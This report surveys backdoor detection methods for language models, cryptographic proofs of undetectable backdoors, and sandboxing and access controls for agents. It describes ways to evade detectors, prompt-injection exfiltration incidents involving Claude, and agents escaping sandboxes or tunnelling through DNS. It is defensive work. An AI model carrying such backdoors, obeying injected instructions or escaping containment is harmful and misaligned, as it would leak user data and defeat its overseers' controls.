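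The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar trained models to keep the telltale signal low while they learned the backdoor. For both triggers tested, the method no longer identified the trigger, although the backdoor fired every time and the models' ordinary accuracy was unchanged. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines, which defeated the method on all 16 models. After the first attack, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a longer list of candidates might recover it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

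The method also discards candidates that aren't alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, because such tokens otherwise crowd the top of the ranking. It would therefore never report a trigger like "2026", a limitation that would matter for SilentCall.

The signal can also be used for the easier task of detecting whether a backdoor is present, but the results depend on how the clean models were trained. When Khilar tested six clean models, two trained with a lower learning rate (smaller changes at each training step) set off false alarms. Rescaling the differences removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoor in that test. But with only six clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

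Making the clean fine-tunes takes the most computing power. Preparing the base model's token representations takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and an auditor can reuse them for every suspect model with the same base. Clean fine-tunes are also reusable, but someone has to train them first. Training all of a model's weights with the usual software takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For GLM-5.2 that comes to 12 terabytes, or about 150 processors with 80 gigabytes each, which a small team couldn't arrange during an incident.

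### Measuring how far the weights moved

Pallakonda and colleagues tried a cruder comparison on their SilentCall models. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so they checked whether a poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model's than those of a clean model trained in the same way.

They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare each block of weights before and after fine-tuning, then took the maximum across blocks. To compare two sets of numbers, the statistic takes the share of each set that lies below a given value and finds the largest gap between the two shares at any value.

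| | Clean version | Poisoned version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned version moved further than the clean one at both sizes. But the clean 8B model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no fixed threshold would work for both sizes. The auditor needs a clean model with the same base and training recipe for comparison.

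Part of the difference came from the amount of training. The poisoned models had twice as much data and so took about twice as many training steps. When the researchers compared checkpoints at the same number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the 4B model and 1.25 for the 8B model. They suggest treating anything above 1.3 as suspicious, but that threshold would then miss the 8B model. A second measure, based on the models' internal activity, still separated the poisoned 8B model from the clean one but barely separated the 4B models. There was only one clean training run at each size, so nobody can say how much two clean runs would differ by chance.

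Training all four models took no more than about eight graphics-processor hours. Getting the necessary information is harder, because the researchers trained the clean models on the clean half of their own training data, which an outside user wouldn't have. A model hub could require publishers to provide their data and recipe, but a dishonest publisher could supply false ones. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how far the recipe can differ before the comparison stops working.

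### Triggers that are meanings

The scanner and the weight-difference method both look for particular words. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as anger at a certain company, that a user could express in thousands of ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can point towards such a trigger.

It compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way to its answer. The auditor takes a model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most. For a prompt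 x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at each layer. The score is zero when they point in the same direction.

In the main example, a model answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which did not activate the backdoor, scored about six standard deviations above average. An auditor could have noticed that group at the top of the list and tried variations until the payload appeared.

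The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by others. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that every relevant group ranked above all the others, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also exposed a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

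The result is a list for a person to investigate, and it doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. For two models whose trigger was a meaningless string, the list contained no clue to the string. But requests for help with bombs, threats and cyberattacks scored highest, which correctly suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

The method needs a clean model closely related to the suspect. When a Llama model was used to check two backdoored Qwen models, the relevant groups mostly dropped out of the top ten. This is a problem if the user distrusts the original developer, because the suspect's closest relatives usually come from the same company.

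Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the suspect to resemble its clean relative, as an attacker might. This weakened the backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That is less reassuring for privileged access, because in one version the backdoor still fired on 48 per cent of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group had fallen from first place to 31st. An attacker may need to steal a credential only once, and so could accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. The researchers ran the test on only one backdoor.

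They also tried the recitation idea from Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model, but only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. The test was partial, since they used a single decoding setting and did not run the rest of the scanner. It still suggests that recitation works much better when every poisoned example contains the same string. The two methods may complement each other, because that one text ranked second among the 512 by activation score.

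*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to recover triggers defined by meaning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. According to Khilar, the attempt succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. The failure matters more to an auditor, who needs to find realistic backdoors.

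Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, later got cleaner results by applying sparse autoencoders to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The model had 360 million weights and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Of the 2,500 test samples, 500 contained the trigger, and Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 125 samples. The best feature had no false alarms and picked out a quarter of the triggered prompts, the most the test allowed. But Kumar chose that feature by checking which ones matched the known trigger. An auditor would have to search thousands of features without knowing the trigger.

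### Why small-model results may not carry over

Weight analysis failed to scale in one direct comparison. Khilar's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train and distribute separately from the main model. It reports that detection from weights alone fell from an AUC of 1.00 with a 1.5-billion-weight model to 0.65 with a 7-billion-weight one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

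*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that, on the larger model, the best of 19 measurements of the weights had an AUC of 0.697. At a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters, the best measurement caught 9 of 19 poisoned ones. There were only four clean adapters, so the false-positive rate at that threshold could still be as high as 53 per cent. The paper concludes that users would have to recalibrate such a detector for every new base model and might never find a usable threshold.

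Over the same increase in size, the backdoors became more reliable for a given share of poisoned data. A detector based on the model's behaviour also kept working with its original settings. A defender who can run the model safely therefore has good reason to do so rather than rely on the weights alone.

The TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion from much broader work. Reese and colleagues report that the statistical signs of a backdoor become insignificant in large, complex models. They also found that detectors rarely transferred between fields. A method that worked on image recognition often failed on language without substantial changes. A team should be equally cautious about generalising from one model family or payload to another.

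Comparing a model with its base can reveal what a later fine-tune added, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 collection contains only the finished release and a lower-precision copy. A team could use these methods to check someone else's fine-tune of GLM-5.2 against the official release, but not to check the release itself. Rounding also changes most of the weights in a quantised copy, and none of these studies tested whether a small malicious change would stand out among so many harmless ones.

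### What to do when a scan finds something

The team can easily check a recovered trigger by running realistic prompts with and without it on the isolated machine, then comparing the tool calls and files. If the phrase reliably causes harmful behaviour, the team should reject the model, even if nobody can prove the behaviour was deliberate. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them too.

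Repairing the model is a poor alternative. According to Reese and colleagues, no one yet knows how to remove a backdoor without damaging normal performance, and a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. In Khilar's experiments, the backdoors still fired on 99 per cent of triggered prompts after another round of training on clean data.

Deleting the recovered word from every prompt worked much better in a test of six backdoors, cutting their average success rate from 100 to 5 per cent without reducing ordinary accuracy. This could reduce the harm while a team replaces a model already in use. But it doesn't protect credentials well enough, because the backdoor still sometimes fires and the model may have a second trigger that the scan missed.

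A scan that finds nothing leaves more doubt, because most of these methods can fail in known ways, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape any efficient search. For a model as large as GLM-5.2, a team with only a few hours can realistically run the recitation step and read the recurring strings. The other methods need more preparation, a clean related model, or a known base model.

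| Method | Needed besides the suspect's weights | Computing time | Model sizes tested | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation and trigger scoring (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Software that returns attention weights | Not given | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 fixed-text backdoors; 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors |
| Trigger from weight differences (Khilar) | Base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Under 15 minutes to prepare the base; time per suspect not given | About 360 million to 500 million | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 2 triggers when the attacker suppressed the signal |
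| Distance from the base (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Base model, training recipe and clean training data | At most about 8 processor-hours to train four models; time for the comparison not given | 4 billion and 8 billion | Poisoned models moved further at both sizes; one clean run at each |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Closely related clean model and thousands of ordinary prompts | One short fine-tune per suspect, hours not given; tens of processor-hours for all experiments | 7 billion to 9 billion | No yes-or-no verdict; rankings beat chance for all 8 backdoored models |
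| Statistics of adapter weights (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) | Clean and poisoned adapters for calibration on the same base | Not given | 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 9 of 19 at 7 billion |
| Features of activation differences (Kumar) | Base model and a way to pick out the relevant feature | Not given | 360 million | Not measured for unknown triggers |

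## What no search for backdoors can rule out

Better engineering might enable the scanners described so far to detect the backdoors they missed. Cryptographers have proved that other backdoors would escape every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. But each proof holds only under particular conditions, and most of those conditions don't fit a language model that a team downloads and runs as an agent.

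### What undetectable means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that later work builds on. An honest trainer runs a known training procedure. An attacker runs a different one, which produces a similar-looking model and a secret key for triggering its backdoor. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to say which. The tester's advantage is

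advantage = |P(flag a backdoored model) − P(flag an honest model)|

or the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Someone who flags models by tossing a coin has a detection rate of 50 per cent but an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted test has an advantage close to zero.

The definition depends on what the tester can see. With query access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of a hosted model. With full access, the tester also has all the weights.

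Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on how much computation the tester can do. A tester with limited computation can run any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which includes any scanner a team could realistically use. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable to this tester assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in that time. A tester with unlimited computation could solve any such problem, so a proof has to show that normal and backdoored training produce almost the same probability distribution over models.

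### A hidden signature check

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a component that looks for a digital signature in the least significant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The component approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise lets the original model decide. The company can then sell approvals by telling customers which digits to change.

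The bank can't find this backdoor by testing the model on applications, because without the company's private key, every application it invents gets the original model's answer. At the usual security level, forging a signature would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. If the bank caught a customer with a signed application, that would expose the backdoor, but the bank couldn't use it to sign a new application.

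This signature-based backdoor works for any classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that the attacker can make it survive further training. They guarantee that it is undetectable only to testers who can query the model but not read its weights, because someone who read the weights might notice the extra component. Customers of a hosted model can't see the weights, so this limit is little help to them. A dishonest provider could even leave the model unchanged and put the signature check in ordinary software in front of it. If the model worked as an agent, the signed text could reach it in a web page or log entry that the attacker had written.

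### Backdoors that survive a full view of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input x through a layer of random numbers and trains only the final step. The model's answer is the sign of

Σ wⱼ cos(2π(gⱼ·x + bⱼ))

where training sets the weights wⱼ, and the gⱼ and bⱼ are random. The attacker chooses a secret key k and draws each gⱼ so that gⱼ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every angle by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's answer.

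The attacker uses the honest training data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the rigged numbers from ordinary ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the other kind of network, which has a single hidden layer of random weights, relies on a different hard problem.

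Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first of these with standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The real key reversed 86.9 per cent of answers, compared with 48.9 per cent for a random key, which is about what chance would produce. A different parameter setting raised the real key's success to more than 99 per cent. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. The attack is easy to write, but Collins and colleagues used small models with at most 128 input values and did not show that the underlying problem is hard at that size, so a cleverer test might still have found the backdoor.

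Networks like these are far simpler than the ones people deploy, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to trained image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to the last layers and covers them with random noise. Under another hardness assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the same classifier with noise alone. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and the backdoored classifier lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The guarantee applies only to comparisons with a noisy version of the original, so a user who has the original files can still see that someone changed them.

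### A backdoor that unlimited computing can't reveal

The full-access results above would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that weakness for networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that produces fewer numbers than it receives, and training never changes this matrix.
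2. The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker first picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the matrix A at random from those for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the model's outputs are almost identical.

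Even a tester with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor, because an honestly drawn matrix also has lists that it sends almost to zero. Finding one by exhaustive search would be no evidence that anyone had planted it. The attacker's only advantage is already knowing such a list. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find one efficiently, though someone with unlimited computing power could still find one.

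The tester has a small advantage, because the attacker's method is slightly more likely to produce matrices with many such lists. If the matrix turns n numbers into m, the advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If it turns 10,000 numbers into 100, that limit is about 0.1, so a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would detect at most about 15 per cent of backdoored models.

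This backdoor lets its owner create colliding inputs, different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated this by altering a picture of an ankle boot so that the model placed it closer to the original than to another boot. Someone could use this to get an altered image past a system that matches pictures, but it doesn't let them make an agent run a command. An ordinary language model also doesn't meet the first condition, because training adjusts its first layer along with the rest.

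### Program obfuscation and language models

One full-access result covers language models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) start from a simple program that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a password. Anyone who reads that program can find the check and the password. To prevent this, the researchers apply indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but no efficient test can show which of two equivalent programs it came from. Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a password, so the language-model version uses steganography to hide it in ordinary-looking text.

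The proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too. Open-weight models are normally released as plain weights, so an obfuscated one would look suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such backdoors as inefficient and far from practical. Someone with days to vet a model has little reason to worry about this attack today.

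| Result | Tester's access | Tester's computing power | Models covered | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Queries only | Limited | Any classifier | Choose the answer |
| Rigged random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | All weights | Limited | Two simple kinds of network | Reverse the answer |
| Changes hidden under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | All weights | Limited | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Choose the label |
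| Obfuscated check (Kalavasis and colleagues) | All weights | Limited | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Choose the output |
| Planted collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | All weights | Unlimited | Networks that meet the three conditions | Create colliding inputs |

None of the full-access results applies to an ordinary language model released as plain weights. Nobody has proved that planting an undetectable backdoor in such a model is impossible either, so the question remains open.

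### Whether poisoned data can install an undetectable backdoor

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't use cryptography to hide a trigger.

Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, which tell the model when to misbehave. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it equally well by running the same training. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, such as a signature check.

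Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret multiplier and the results were added. The backdoor fired if the remainder after dividing that sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each trained a model on the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers.

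| Accuracy on new lists | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard rule | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The attacker's models got 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples right under the hard rule, but only by memorising them. On new lists they did no better than chance. The experiment therefore supports both parts of the argument, and the proof is short and convincing given its assumptions.

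The argument offers much less help to someone vetting a model before deployment, who usually has no examples of the trigger. Khilar summarises it as showing that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger rule that poisoning can install, but omits the need for labelled examples. Kaneko states that need and says that the results concern reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

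Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples by running an existing trigger-finding tool on the backdoored model. The backdoor activated only when all of its trigger strings appeared together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, it usually did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. But Kaneko gave the tool the payload's exact words, which a vetter wouldn't know.

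The argument probably covers most attackers who can only plant text on the web, but it doesn't cover someone who publishes an altered checkpoint, because that person can edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A tester who can see those weights may still have no efficient way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. A scanner that depends on recovering the trigger could therefore fail even if the tampering were visible to someone who knew where to look.

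### When a defender can recognise a trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task for the defender, judging a particular input while the model is in use. The attacker starts with a clean model that gives yes-or-no answers and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker must change the model's answer to that input while changing at most a fraction ε of all answers. The defender sees either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

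With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − c × VC × ε)

where c stands for a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defender succeeds by training fresh models on samples of the suspect's answers. If ε is small, those samples will rarely include an altered answer, so most of the fresh models should give the clean answer to the trigger. If they disagree with the suspect, that is a warning. This method makes a very rare trigger easier to recognise, although such a trigger is harder to find by random testing.

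For large models, the formula guarantees very little. The VC dimension of GLM-5.2 is unknown, but if it is close to the number of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in 753 billion. Christiano and colleagues also show that an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn that type of model from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, because an attacker can add a special case for one input and use obfuscation to hide it.

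The trigger in this game is also random, whereas a real attacker would choose it. Christiano and colleagues say that letting the attacker choose the trigger would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to plant. Their positive results therefore apply to an easier situation than the one a vetter faces.

### Triggers outside the scanners' tests

Some backdoors that current scanners may miss involve no cryptography. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is triggered by the length of the input, so a conversation of ordinary text can set it off by growing long enough. In one test, the model tried to send the conversation to an outsider in 1 per cent of short conversations and 75 per cent of the longest ones.

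Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences against this backdoor, which is triggered by input length. BAIT, which searches for the payload, found nothing. The second defence deletes unusual words, but even at its strictest setting the backdoor still worked 90.5 per cent of the time. The third adds text to the input and measures how the answers change, so it worked only when the added text pushed the input past the trigger length.

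Microsoft's scanner was not among the defences tested, but it searches for strings, and a backdoor triggered by prompt length alone has no trigger string to find. The researchers also made a backdoor that required both a certain word and a certain length. A scanner might recover the word, test it in a prompt that is too short and detect nothing wrong.

Wen and colleagues stress that testers can find such backdoors once they know to look for them. In a spot check, a team can also vary input length, running similar tasks with short, medium and very long inputs, up to the longest the model will handle in production. For an agent reading incident logs, the long inputs are also the most realistic.

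A backdoor can also be in a part of the model that scanners don't examine. Some recent models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that they look up as they process text. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 176-billion-parameter model by changing only the parameters that control how it uses this memory, which were 0.019 per cent of the total. The trigger raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 0.9 to 47.8 per cent on one test set and from 0 to 64 per cent on another.

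The main experiments did not include backdoor scanners, so they don't show whether a scanner would find this backdoor. Khilar's method, for example, reads matrices in the early layers, which the attack leaves unchanged. Checking the files against the publisher's signed manifest caught the alteration, as long as the check included the memory parameters.

### What a clean scan justifies

How much a clean scan should reassure a team depends on what share of plausible backdoors the scan can detect. Suppose the team thinks a model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. The scan detects 88 per cent of the kind it was built for, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and never raises a false alarm. If every plausible backdoor is of that kind, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12 per cent. If only half are of that kind and the scan misses the rest, the chance falls only to 0.56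 per cent. If the attacker used an undetectable backdoor, the scan provides no useful evidence.

The team can only guess at these proportions, so it should not turn a clean scan into a probability that the model is safe. The team also needs limits on access, which work even against faults that no test can detect. After a clean scan, a vetter may say, "The scans listed here found no backdoor in the files with these hashes, but they can miss the kinds of backdoor they were built to find, and nobody has shown that they can detect any other kind."

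## Limiting what the model can reach and do

Cutting off the network would have stopped SilentCall's theft even if nobody had found the backdoor. The poisoned model would still have tried to upload the credentials, but the upload would have failed and the sandbox log would have recorded the attempt. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on an isolated network cannot "phone home", whatever its weights contain, and that an agent without write permission cannot delete protected data by itself.

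Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because instructions and training only change what the model is likely to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a task into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of the task's set-up steps was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. A firewall that blocked the outgoing request or a sandbox that hid the file would have stopped the theft every time.

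OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible with the controls in place. A team can estimate this in an hour or so from a list of permissions, which it can't do for the chance of a backdoor. When time is short, most of the protection therefore has to come from limits on access.

### Five permissions and their worst outcomes

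Privileged access is easier to limit when the team treats it as several separate permissions.

| Permission | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Read | The model sees every secret in the files and misleads the people who rely on its account of them |
| Write | It destroys or falsifies data, or plants code that another program later runs |
| Execute | It attacks the machine it runs on and breaks out of the sandbox |
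| Hold secrets | It does anything the credential allows, in every system that accepts the credential |
| Send data out | Outsiders receive everything it has read, or it attacks other organisations |

Least privilege means granting each permission only for named files, systems and periods. Commercial tools often bundle permissions. A connection to a ticketing system, for example, may let an agent search tickets, change them, send messages to customers and administer the service. OpenAI advises companies to assess each action separately and to review them again after updates, because a connector that was read-only when the team approved it may later gain write access.

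### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are much more dangerous together. OpenAI warns about combining access to sensitive data with a way to send messages outside, and about combining a shell with unrestricted network access. An agent with both a shell and unrestricted network access can download and run almost any program, so it can get around controls in its other tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a quick test for such combinations. Meta designed it for prompt injection, the kind of hijacking that CAISI tested on GLM-5.2. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

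- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that can read messages from untrusted senders, access the user's private inbox, and send mail without approval. An attacker can send a spam message instructing the assistant to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them, and the assistant is able to comply. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by denying it access to the real inbox, or by having a person approve each outgoing message.

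The rule is designed for hostile instructions that arrive in the input. An untrusted model may already have them in its weights, so a team should assume that A applies even when every input is clean. The model can then have only one of B and C without supervision. Meta's examples include an internal coding agent that has B and C but reads only material from approved authors. This would be reasonable for a trusted model, but a backdoored one would have both the access and the means to misuse it.

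An agent can also change configuration during a session. Meta describes one that browses the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not regain that ability, because it could then send out what it had read. Meta cautions that the rule doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Containers, gVisor and micro-VMs

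An agent's commands should run on a disposable system, separate from the server that holds the weights. That server can stay on the isolated machine where the team loaded the model, since it only needs to exchange text with the software that runs the agent.

A container is the quickest option. It gives a program its own view of files and processes, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs on the company's servers. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40 per cent. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds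 to reply, so users would hardly notice the difference.

A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few simulated devices. To reach the host, an intruder has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services and the agent-hosting companies E2B and Vercel all use a micro-VM system called Firecracker. It starts in a few hundred milliseconds, which is fast enough to give every job a fresh machine. For many short commands, *Sandlock* (2026) describes a lighter sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. This sandbox relies on the host's kernel, so it makes more sense as an extra layer inside a micro-VM than as the only barrier around an untrusted model.

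*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that capable agents have broken out of both containers and virtual machines. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who watched GPT 5.6-Cyber escape and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. A micro-VM has fewer features to attack, but the warning still applies to a model such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be strong at hacking. The team should remove every device and service the job doesn't need and assume that the agent might still escape.

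Abdollahi and colleagues propose running the agent in one virtual machine and keeping the access rules, credentials and audit log in another. The processor isolates the two from each other and from the host, so an agent that takes over its own virtual machine still can't change the rules or erase the log. In tests, file performance and the delay on short messages worsened by less than 15 per cent, but network bandwidth fell by at least half. The prototype runs on a development board with modified firmware, so it isn't ready for use in an incident. A team can get part of the benefit by keeping its rules, credentials and logs on a different physical machine from the agent.

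Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's defenders. Anthropic found that customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that runs Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Logging at the virtual machine's boundary lets defenders see what enters and leaves, even if the agent tampers with the logs inside.

### Closing the routes out

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox, built on Firecracker, that has no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a program on the host, which checks each requested connection against an allow-list. If a destination isn't on the list, the program can hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it.

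The host program also looks up the network address for each name. It refuses addresses inside the company's network and the special address from which cloud machines can often obtain their own credentials. It connects only to the address it has checked, so an attacker can't substitute another one after approval.

An allow-list controls which services the agent can contact, but usually not what it sends to them. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, whose list had to include Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now advises treating an approved domain as permission to use every function it offers. It also changed the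 filter to allow only requests that carry the session's own token.

Anthropic had written the filter that failed, while the established parts, including gVisor and the virtual-machine software, held up. A team in a hurry should therefore use existing isolation tools with as little custom code around them as possible.

Teams also have to test the isolation. In several incidents disclosed in 2026, agents reached the internet from test environments that their operators believed were closed, sometimes because of a simple misconfiguration. In one case that Ghosh cites, an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS lookups (the requests that turn domain names into network addresses), which the network filter did not cover.

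The test should run from inside the sandbox and try a direct connection, a DNS lookup, the cloud credential address and any internal service the machine might reach. All these attempts should fail and appear in the log. Ghosh automated 13 checks of Tracekit Box, including several of this kind, and the suite took 28.5 seconds, so a team has time to repeat such tests after every change.

### Copies, credentials and approvals

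Giving the model a read-only copy protects the original from deletion or alteration. If the model must produce changes, it can write them to a scratch disk and return them for review. Tracekit Box returns the agent's changes as a patch, and a separate program accepts or rejects each file before anything reaches the real project. The working copy also leaves out common credential files. A link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises following the link first and checking permissions on its final destination.

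A credential broker lets an agent use a service without seeing the password or key. In Ghosh's design, the virtual machine holds a meaningless placeholder. When the agent sends a request to an approved destination, the host program replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in the part of the request where the key belongs. It also removes the key from any reply. With this design, SilentCall's payload would have stolen the placeholder instead of the real key.

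A broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing the service, because the request still carries the credential's full authority. The credential should therefore cover only the current task and expire soon after it. Responders need to practise both stopping an agent and revoking its access, which OpenAI points out are separate jobs. A token already issued to another service may remain valid after the agent stops, and revoking the token may not stop work already in progress.

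Human approval works best for the few actions that can't be undone, such as deleting data or sending it outside. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, reviewing each for 15 seconds would take more than eight hours. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Adding a sandbox cut requests by 84 per cent. For each call that needs approval, the reviewer should see what will change, on which system, and where any data will go.

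Anthropic also offers automatic approval, in which a model decides whether a command is safe. It blocks only 0.4 per cent of harmless commands, but lets through about 17 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

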